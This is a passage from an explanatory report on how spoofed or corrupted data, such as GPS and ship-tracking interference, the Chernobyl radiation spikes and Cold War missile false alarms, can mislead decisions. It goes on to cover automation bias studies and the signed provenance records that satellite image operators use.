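Data that aircraft record automatically are a better guide. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost the GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025, although the last figure is provisional. The rate rose 43 percent in two years, with nearly all of the increase in 2024. These figures count lost signals rather than false positions, and solar storms or faulty television transmitters can also cause signal loss. IATA is still working on a way to count spoofing, the more dangerous problem,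 in the same data.

The areas with the worst interference include the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East, the Baltic and parts of the Arctic. IATA has also found problem areas in India, Myanmar, Africa and South America. It considers armed forces the main source of the deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation, and says some states have continued the interference despite requests from the UN's aviation agency.

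Interference has made some flights change route or divert. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. A false position can also cause the system that warns pilots of high ground to issue a pull-up alert when there is nothing ahead, or to stay silent when there is. IATA says that backup systems keep flights safe, and its summary of the 51 airline accidents in 2025 attributes none of them to interference.

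None of this involves AI. The warning system works as designed, but it compares a false position with its stored map of the terrain. The aircraft also broadcasts that position to controllers and flight-tracking websites, so an AI model using tracking data to follow an evacuation or an airlift would receive the error too.

### False positions at sea

Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Companies collect the broadcasts and sell maps of the world's shipping. A broadcast can be false because somebody made it up, or because the ship's receiver has picked up counterfeit satellite navigation signals, in which case the crew may believe it too.

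Interference with satellite navigation affected ships near the Strait of Hormuz before the Iran war. On 18 May 2025 UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that takes reports from merchant ships, issued an advisory about interference there that had lasted several hours. The ship insurer Steamship Mutual reproduced the advisory for its members. The interference affected equipment that combined American, European and Russian navigation satellites, so using three systems provided little redundancy. The electronic chart, radar plotter, AIS and distress radio also drew on the same positions, so one fault affected them all, and an officer who checked the chart against AIS would have found that they agreed.

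Interference became far more widespread once the war began on 28 February 2026. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the maritime intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf and later more than 1,650. On 9 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships in the region, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours. By 12 April JMIC described the interference as localised and sporadic. In November, however, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

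Many of the false positions were obviously wrong. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships that appeared to be at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. The tanker *Asprouda* seemed to be travelling at 102 knots, although tankers of its type usually travel at about 16.

Others were more believable. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that on 10 March ships off the coast of the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait, as if traffic were starting to move again. The tracking platform MarineTraffic replayed the data and found that the tracks did not match the headings the ships were reporting or the movements of other vessels at the time. It concluded that the ships had not followed those routes. The analytics firm Kpler said that it had stepped up its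 filtering of false crossings and port calls, but Schuler does not say whether any of this filtering uses AI.

People responded to the interference mostly by trusting their instruments less. JMIC advised crews to check satellite positions against radar and landmarks and to put more people on the bridge in narrow waters. It also warned that its traffic counts missed ships that had switched off AIS or lost satellite navigation.

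In September, commercial tracking data showed only single-digit numbers of ships passing through the strait in each direction, while US naval data showed about 30 passages a day, according to JMIC. Even at nine ships each way, the commercial data would have missed about 12 passages a day. Some of the missing ships had probably switched off AIS to avoid attack, so spoofing may not explain the whole difference. Either way, an AI model that estimated oil exports from AIS alone would have been wrong, and nothing in its input would have revealed the error.

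### The tanker *Khat Shekan*

An Iranian supertanker that appeared on MarineTraffic and some other platforms on 22 November 2026 may not exist, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). The ship, called *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker"), seemed to be leaving the Gulf with crude oil for China. By the next day its signals placed it beyond the US warships blockading Iran, which no other ship had got past since July.

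Analysts exposed the fake ship within about a day by checking its history, without needing a satellite image. The ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for its whole working life. It had made no recorded voyage before that Sunday, and several other tracking services did not list it. MarineTraffic, which had displayed the ship, said its analysis pointed to spoofing.

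Searching a ship's history would not expose every false identity so easily. Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil often took the identities of demolished ships, which have real histories, so an analyst would also have to check whether the original ship was still in service.

Nobody has shown who sent the signals. Analysts suspected that Tehran wanted to show how easily it could confuse monitoring of the strait. Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. gCaptain mentions no military or commercial decision that followed, and no AI system that read the data. US forces near the reported position could look for the tanker themselves. Software that counted blockade runners using only that platform would have reported the first in four months, just after Washington had widened the blockade and while President Trump was considering new attacks.

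### The radiation spikes at Chernobyl

On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant, the site of the 1986 disaster. Over the next day, readings from dozens of radiation detectors in the surrounding exclusion zone rose suddenly. The detectors send their readings by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, where software processes them for a public online map.

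Ukraine's nuclear regulator said that heavy military vehicles might have raised radiation levels at Chornobyl by stirring up contaminated soil. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, passed on this explanation on 25 February in *Update 1* (2022). It judged the reported readings, of up to 9.46 microsieverts per hour, to be low and no danger to the public. Ukrainian officials also said that the occupation and fighting made it impossible to establish the cause, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Two months later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, still attributed the rises to heavy equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Radiation level at Chornobyl NPP normal*.

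Zetter (2023), in *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, found that the highest readings, at two detectors, had reached 93 microsieverts per hour by the morning of 25 February, about ten times the figure in the IAEA's statement. A Finnish radiation inspector told her that a level above 100 for more than 48 hours would normally trigger an evacuation. These spikes were far shorter, and readings returned to normal within three hours at detectors that kept working.

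In *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) used a model to test the official explanation that vehicles had caused the spikes by stirring up soil. They assumed that vehicles had thrown the top 3 centimetres of soil within 50 metres of a detector into the air and kept it there for an hour, which would be worse than a dust storm. This could raise the reading to at most three times its normal level, but one detector had recorded 576 times its normal level. Lifting the soil adds little to the reading because the detector already measures its radiation from the ground.

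Wood and colleagues also ruled out a leak from the plant. The first detector to spike was about 17 kilometres away, the pattern did not fit the wind, and readings were normal when detectors came back online from 28 February. Interference with the detectors themselves seemed unlikely, since networks elsewhere in Ukraine showed nothing similar near the fighting. They thought it more plausible that military activity had disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. A detector in the town of Slavutych that was known to have a cable connection showed no spike, which fits this idea. But they couldn't establish which other cable connections still worked, and presented their explanation as a hypothesis that needed testing.

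Ground measurements strengthened the case that the spikes did not reflect real radiation. In 2022, a team led by Ukraine's regulator, which had proposed the soil explanation, surveyed the zone, including places where detectors had spiked. The team found radiation levels similar to those before the invasion and called the soil explanation "barely plausible", according to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024). Dust that caused such high readings in the air would have left contamination where it settled.

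Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who writes the blog Reversemode and had earlier found weaknesses in other makes of radiation detector, obtained the raw readings with their timestamps. According to Zetter, he noticed that groups of 7, 9 or 11 detectors often spiked at the same moment although they were miles apart, while detectors closer to them showed no spike. Santamarta concluded that somebody had plausibly fabricated the readings, most likely on the server that processed them, not at the detectors. The abstract of his 2023 talk, listed in Thinkst's catalogue of security research, refers only to "the possibility that data may have been fabricated".

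The timing is the best evidence for Santamarta's view over the disrupted-reception explanation. Wood and colleagues said that disrupted reception might leave no pattern in space or time, but Santamarta found a strong pattern in time. The pattern is not decisive, because one burst of interference could affect several transmissions at once. Santamarta considers electromagnetic interference extremely unlikely, but the analysis he describes concerns the detectors' electronics, so it does not directly address radio reception.

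Nobody has direct proof of fabrication, and the best evidence is probably gone. Ukrainian officials say that Russian soldiers took the server's hard drive. The detectors store only their latest 12,800 readings, and Santamarta knows of no attempt to copy the February 2022 readings before new ones replaced them. Air filters at some stations could have shown whether the radiation was real, but Zetter could not establish whether anyone had collected them after the occupation, when there were landmines in the zone.

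If the data was falsified, it is also unknown who did it. Zetter notes that Russia and Ukraine both had access and a possible motive. Russia was claiming that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb" at Chernobyl, and Ukraine could have wanted to alarm the West. She labels this speculation. The agency that manages the exclusion zone told her it would consider an investigation only after the war.

Governments and the press relied on the readings. Santamarta says that millions of people looked at the online maps and that media outlets and officials used them as their only source. Ukraine condemned Russia for creating a radiation risk to Europe. Neither the IAEA's statement nor Zetter mentions an evacuation. If the readings were false, the IAEA was right that there was no danger but had an incomplete figure and the wrong explanation.

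There is no sign that AI read the detector data. The closest link is a study of the first weeks of the war. *Open-Source Intelligence for Detection of Radiological Events and Syndromes* (Stone, Heslop and colleagues, 2023) reviewed that period using two early-warning tools. One was EPIWATCH, an AI-driven system that searches news reports for signs of disease outbreaks, and the other collected Twitter posts. The researchers searched EPIWATCH by hand for radiation terms and did not use its machine classification, so the study did not test its AI.

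Both tools found rises in reports, and Stone and colleagues concluded that such sources could give early warning of radiation hazards. But a count of reports measures how much people are writing about radiation. EPIWATCH's largest peak came on 4 March, when a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant during a Russian attack made news around the world. False readings would produce reports just as real ones do, so an AI system that treated those reports as confirmation of the readings would be counting the same error twice.

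The online map had the same weakness. Almost all the readings from its 66 separate instruments passed through one base station and one server, so a single fault or intruder there could affect them all. Wood and colleagues recommend a mixture of wired and wireless detectors for this reason. Software could also have flagged the odd pattern on the first night by comparing each detector with its neighbours, without knowing the cause.

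### Interference in radar images

Radar satellites can also pick up signals from other transmitters, and a strong one on a frequency close to Sentinel-1's can add bright streaks to its images. Some air-defence radars cause these streaks, including the American Patriot system's. In 2022 Bellingcat released a tool that searches Sentinel-1 images for the streaks to help people locate active radars of this kind.

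Those streaks are almost certainly a side effect. Crews run air-defence radars to find aircraft and missiles, and they have good reason not to reveal their position in a public satellite image. Interference from other radar satellites, which the Copernicus flood service marks in its warning layer, is also accidental. Someone could transmit deliberately to spoil an image, but the result might look much the same, so a single image would be poor evidence of intent. Streaks that appeared only when a satellite passed over one sensitive site would be more suspicious.

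Automatic systems read these images. The flood service's three algorithms, which do not use deep learning, all look for unusually weak echoes, so extra brightness would be more likely to hide floodwater than to make dry land look flooded. A tool that compares radar images from before and after a disaster, as WFP's does, could mistake a streak in only one of them for damage.

A person who opens the image will often spot the interference, because it appears as a streak that cuts straight across rivers, fields and coastlines. Fainter interference is harder to see. If someone reads a flood map without its warning layer, a flooded village under a streak will look like dry land. There seems to be no public record of a relief decision that resulted from such a streak.

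## How could corrupted data lead to a wrong decision?

The best records of officials reacting to false data come from false alarms in Cold War missile-warning systems. No adversary caused these alarms, and none involved AI. But in each case trained people saw false data on equipment they had good reason to trust, and had only minutes to decide whether it was true.

### A test attack on live screens

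On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, and screens there showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The system automatically passed the warning to other command centres, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a declassified memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines alone. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they started the procedure for responding to a mass attack. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that the warning satellites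 and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, the command centres conferred and judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

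Two other accounts are less reassuring and conflict with Brown's memo. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive writes that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but he wrote soon after the event and had access to the people involved.

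Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a computer test and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a test centre separate from the warning system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. This was sensible because it kept test data out of the live system whatever the cause had been.

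### The faulty chip

SAC's display gave another false warning seven months later, at about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. It showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the incident from declassified documents.

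That should have ended the alarm, but other screens kept showing missiles. The Pentagon called a conference at 2.39. NORAD judged the information false a minute later, yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a level that brings in the most senior commanders. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific two minutes later. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

NORAD's computers constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines were working. A chip worth less than 50 cents had replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD put the computers back in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and on 6 June false numbers appeared again. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

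Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack, but they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers and worked through their checklists. However, the steps they took were reversible, and nobody came close to launching a missile.

In the best-known story about these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the assistant rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more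 likely, because that alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington and one screen showed 2,020 missiles.

Brown concluded that people would catch such errors. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose criticism the Archive summarises, thought this too optimistic. He argued that officials might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. An overlap with a missile test was a realistic possibility. According to GAO, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, and one appeared at first to be heading for the United States. The faulty chip caused its first serious alarm less than three months later.

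### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a US missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) explain in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with about 15 from ground radars. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year.

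Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. He believed the US would start a nuclear war only with a massive strike, and he knew the system had flaws. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov therefore decided before the best evidence could arrive, and he described the decision as a gut feeling.

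The probable cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana were aligned so that high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled the glow of a rocket. The system had misread real light recorded by the sensors. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same fields from a very different angle.

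It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts often credit him with doing so. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet Union never made launching on a warning its main plan. Its commanders expected enough forces to survive an attack to retaliate afterwards. If he is right, a mistaken report from Petrov would probably not have led straight to a launch. It would still have given leaders false information when they worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

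Petrov recognised the false alarm using general knowledge, because five missiles made no sense as an attack. That kind of judgement would have been much less useful in November 1979, when the false data came from a scenario meant to resemble a real mass attack. The American officers caught that error by checking separate data from the satellites and radars.

### How often people accept wrong advice

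Petrov distrusted his equipment. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to trust a machine too readily. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms of it. In errors of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and in errors of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more. In the five harder rounds, they had 7 seconds instead of 10, and one feature was completely hidden.

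In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the teammate was an AI, they did so about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and a hidden feature, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Calling the AI well tested added less than 2 percentage points.

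Knowledge of AI made a bigger difference. After adjustment for other factors, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 25 percent for people who knew a little more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

Some of the advice was correct, so these figures show how often it changed people's minds but not how often it misled them. Kahn and colleagues more directly measured how often people were misled. In 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

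| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft judged correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The 18 and 8 percent figures are more useful for judging the danger of corrupted data because the lower pair, 9.0 and 3.9 percent, also counts rounds in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Even 18 percent may understate how persuasive the AI was, since some participants had probably already made the same mistake and had nothing to change.

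The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which is probably an overestimate. The number of rounds matches the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who gave the right answer from the start.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, though they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing during practice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. But the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did.

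The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested. The researchers see this as well-placed trust, which is reasonable when only the adviser's ability is in doubt. But a thoroughly tested model can still be wrong about a tampered image, and its good test record would make people more likely to believe it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be least likely to question the output of a system that has worked well for months.

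The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss something because a machine failed to flag it. Data altered to hide things could cause this kind of error, for example when a change map shows a damaged street as intact.

### How speed, scores and merged displays hide bad data

In each easier round of these experiments, people saw the AI's advice next to a genuine picture with enough information to check whether the advice was right. Real users often have less information.

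Corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision partly because AI speeds up the work and leaves people less time to check the data. Kahn and colleagues report that the US military used its Maven system extensively in the war against Iran to give senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier work, a US Army corps with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were probably not checking raw data, but a team of 20 handling the same number of targets still has far less time to open the image behind each one.

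A model calculates its confidence score from the same input as its answer, so if the input is corrupted, the score is not independent evidence that the answer is right. The US Air Force's missile-recognition model was overconfident even though no one had tampered with its data.

Organisations can also write rules that rely too heavily on an AI system's scores. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used to suggest targets in Gaza, described operators with only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If a commander sets the level too low, or corrupted data pushes scores above it, an officer can follow the rules exactly and still approve the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would be a fault in the organisation's procedures,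 not automation bias in the officer.

Merging several sources into one display removes a different safeguard, the ability to check one source against another. The officers in 1979 could compare NORAD's processed picture with data straight from the sensors. They could not have done this if their only screen had shown a combined assessment. Podvig asks readers to imagine the 1980 numbers as an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. He argues that calling NORAD might not help if its own staff did not know how the system had produced the assessment.

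Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed. The crews' organisation routinely relied on the automatic settings, so human and machine errors combined.

Rejecting correct data can be just as deadly as trusting corrupted data. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that reading with their own wrong one. Teaching crews to distrust their screens would therefore not be a safe response to corrupted data, because the screens are usually right.

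### Could a forged image start a war?

The Federation of American Scientists considers panic and lost trust a more likely result of fake satellite images than a war or a misdirected strike. But in 2019 a US government geospatial analyst warned that manipulated images could mislead military planners. The concern is older than generative AI. After the 1980 alarms, a report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater raised the possibility that an enemy might deliberately feed "stray and erroneous data" into the warning system to confuse the people using it.

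The record mostly supports the federation's view of public fakes. No public account shows that any of the Iran war forgeries changed a military decision. Even false data inside the American warning system did not lead to a launch.

The Cold War alarms also show that entirely false data can cause military action. Fighters and command aircraft took off, and bomber crews started their engines. The Chernobyl radiation readings, which officials relied on, are a similar civilian case. Officials are much more likely to act on false data that reaches them through a channel they already trust.

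The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. The federation is talking about images made for the public, while the planners' problem arises if a corrupted image gets into the data that an armed force or agency uses. No such case is publicly known, though an armed force would probably keep one secret.

The response to a false alarm can also cause trouble. If bombers start their engines because of one, another country's sensors could accurately detect that real activity. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official said he could not rule it out and hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter about the November 1979 alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly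 concerned by press reports that the top US leaders had not been told.

There is less evidence for panic than expected, given how often people warn about it. The clearest case is still the brief market fall after the fake Pentagon picture. The federation's concern about trust has stronger support.

### When people dismiss real evidence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Verification work then confirmed that the photograph was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Carnegie Endowment for International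 Peace).

Alimardani and Rigot attribute the strike to the United States. The verified photograph shows only the graves, so it cannot establish who carried out the strike, what the intended target was, or how many people died. The death toll comes from the Iranian authorities. But calling a genuine photograph fake made these questions harder to discuss and left bereaved families having to prove that their loss was real.

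Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that people with something to hide gain from doubt about whether evidence is real. The Federation of American Scientists, in its criticism of Google's image tool, describes how this could work with satellite images. A government facing strong evidence that its forces had hit a school could publish a forged image that showed suspicious tunnels at the site, or one that showed the school undamaged. Casting doubt on all the images might be enough, even if the forgery did not convince everyone.

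Ordinary people can also make false accusations of fakery in good faith. Alimardani and Rigot describe the case of Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. But misspelled English is common on cheap textiles in places where people use it as decoration. Garbled text can be a sign of forgery, and it helped expose the fake picture of painted decoy jets, but here it led the accusers to the wrong conclusion.

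Disbelief can also affect urgent decisions. During the Israeli attacks of June 2025, Israel warned people in Tehran to evacuate. Some warnings were vague or inaccurate, and some arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated alerts and fake official messages circulated at the same time, so residents had to guess which warnings were real. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this distrust increased the danger from the bombing.

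It is hard to say how much of the distrust AI caused. Their own account puts much of the blame on decades of lies by the Iranian state and on Israel's record. Many Iranians would probably have doubted both governments anyway, but AI gave them another reason to, and it made genuine pictures easy to dismiss for anyone who wanted to.

### What states have promised about human control

Governments have responded to the risk of machine error mainly by promising to keep people in charge. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it says states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures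 to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible".

The United States and China discussed the subject at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their public accounts differ. President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account calls for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

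Bessent's version is a weak commitment even if both governments accept it, because a person can be involved in a decision without having the time, authority or information to find an error. The officers who ordered crews to start their engines in 1980 were involved in the decision, and so were the crews of the Patriot systems.

Training is more practical, and the West Point results suggest it may help people who can check the machine's advice. It helps much less when someone sees only the corrupted picture. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because participants could not confirm the answer themselves. Following wrong advice may be reasonable when people cannot check it.

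That person can still ask whether the picture makes sense, as Petrov did, and can insist on waiting for other evidence. In 1983 the ground radars needed only minutes to show whether missiles were coming, but a relief team with a doubtful flood map may have to wait days for the next satellite image.

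## Can provenance records show that an image is genuine?

A relief team waiting for another satellite pass can use a signed provenance record to check within seconds whether the file it already has is the one the satellite operator sent. The check fails if someone altered the file on the way, even if the change is too small for an analyst to see. Signed records are therefore probably the strongest defence against tampering after capture, but they are much weaker evidence that a picture is true.

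Most satellite images already come with metadata giving the satellite, time and place. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that ordinary metadata offers little protection because anyone who handles the file can edit it. The same goes for an informal chain of custody, such as a folder name or an email that says where a file came from. A signed record ties this information to the file, so later changes to either can be detected.

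### How a signed record works

The provider's software first uses a public formula to turn the whole file into a number of fixed length, called a hash or fingerprint. Anyone who runs the same formula on the same file gets the same number.

A toy formula shows why changing one pixel changes an image's fingerprint. For an image of four pixels, the formula starts with a total of zero. At each pixel, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the pixel's brightness, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The last total is the fingerprint.

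| Brightness of the four pixels | Running total | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 60, 61, 200 | 52, 675, 49, 722 | 722 |
| 52, 61, 61, 200 | 52, 676, 80, 686 | 686 |

Nobody could see the change from 60 to 61, but it alters every total that follows. The toy formula has only 997 possible results, so it would be easy to find another image with the fingerprint 722. SHA-256, a widely used formula, has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody has found two files with the same fingerprint.

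A fingerprint alone is not enough, because whoever alters the file can compute a new fingerprint and send that instead. The provider therefore signs the fingerprint using a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. In RSA, a common signature system, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and a valid signature *s* for a fingerprint *h* satisfies

*s*ᵉ mod *n* = *h*,

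where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. With a toy public key of *n* = 1081 and *e* = 3, the signature for 722 is 98, because 98³ is 941,192, which leaves a remainder of 722. A user who receives the altered image computes a fingerprint of 686, but the signature still gives 722, so the check fails. To get round this, a forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 686. Trial and error would soon find one here, but real keys have hundreds of digits or more, and there is no known practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key.

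Legitimate processing also changes the pixels. When software corrects a radar image for terrain and resamples it to 20-metre cells, the new file has a different fingerprint, so the original signature no longer matches. Each organisation that processes the image therefore has to add its own signed entry, with the fingerprints of the files it received and produced and a description of what it did. A user works backwards from the file they have, checking that the input fingerprint in each entry matches the output fingerprint in the entry before.

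Checking an image's fingerprint against its provenance record catches a kind of tampering that other checks are likely to miss. The tiny alterations that ruined the change maps in the tests by Yu, Xu and Ghamisi would change the fingerprint, just as a painted-on bomb crater would. An agency is protected only if it checks the file just before the model reads it, because someone could alter the image after an earlier check.

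### Which satellite operators sign their images?

Satellogic, a commercial satellite operator, has digitally signed every delivery since 8 September 2025, according to its *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables*. Each package contains a list of SHA-256 fingerprints, one for every file, and an RSA signature on the list. A customer downloads Satellogic's public key from its website, uses it to check the signature and then checks each file against the list.

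Customers can use the images without running the check. The check also ignores files that somebody has added to the package, so an agency should load only the files on the list. A bigger limitation is that Satellogic signs the package after processing the images, so the signature can't show whether anything went wrong between the satellite and the finished product.

Planet, Vantor and Airbus do not appear to publish anything similar, though they may sign deliveries for particular customers. If they publish nothing of the kind, a newsroom that receives one of their pictures from somebody else can check it only by asking the company.

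The European Union handles data from its Sentinel satellites differently. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, which distributes the data, has a Traceability Service that keeps one central log of signed entries, called traces. A trace gives a product's fingerprint and records when an archive created, copied or deleted it, or marked it as obsolete. Anyone can check a product that has a trace without logging in, but only approved organisations with a certificate can add traces.

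The log can also link a product to the earlier products it came from, which helps trace the effects of an honest mistake. If a faulty calibration spoiled one set of measurements, the log shows which later products were affected. It does not record what users do with the data, so an aid agency would have to keep its own records of which image went into which damage map.

Signing earlier in the process is harder. Many operators now rent ground stations from other companies, and an intruder there could alter an image before the operator receives it. *A step toward working with untrusted ground stations* (Toomey and Crosby, 2022) explains that the verification tools for ordinary photographs do not suit raw satellite imagery. For one class of processing steps, it proposes running the step in reverse and comparing the result with the original signature, so the user does not need to see the original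 image. Engineers have also designed tamper-resistant hardware that would sign each image aboard the satellite, along with its time and place of capture.

### The European Space Agency's projects

The European Space Agency's *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain* (2020) called for a secure record of processing steps, partly because processing increasingly takes place on outside platforms. In 2023, according to Thales, the agency chose the start-up 3IPK and the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space to build a traceability system using a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter.

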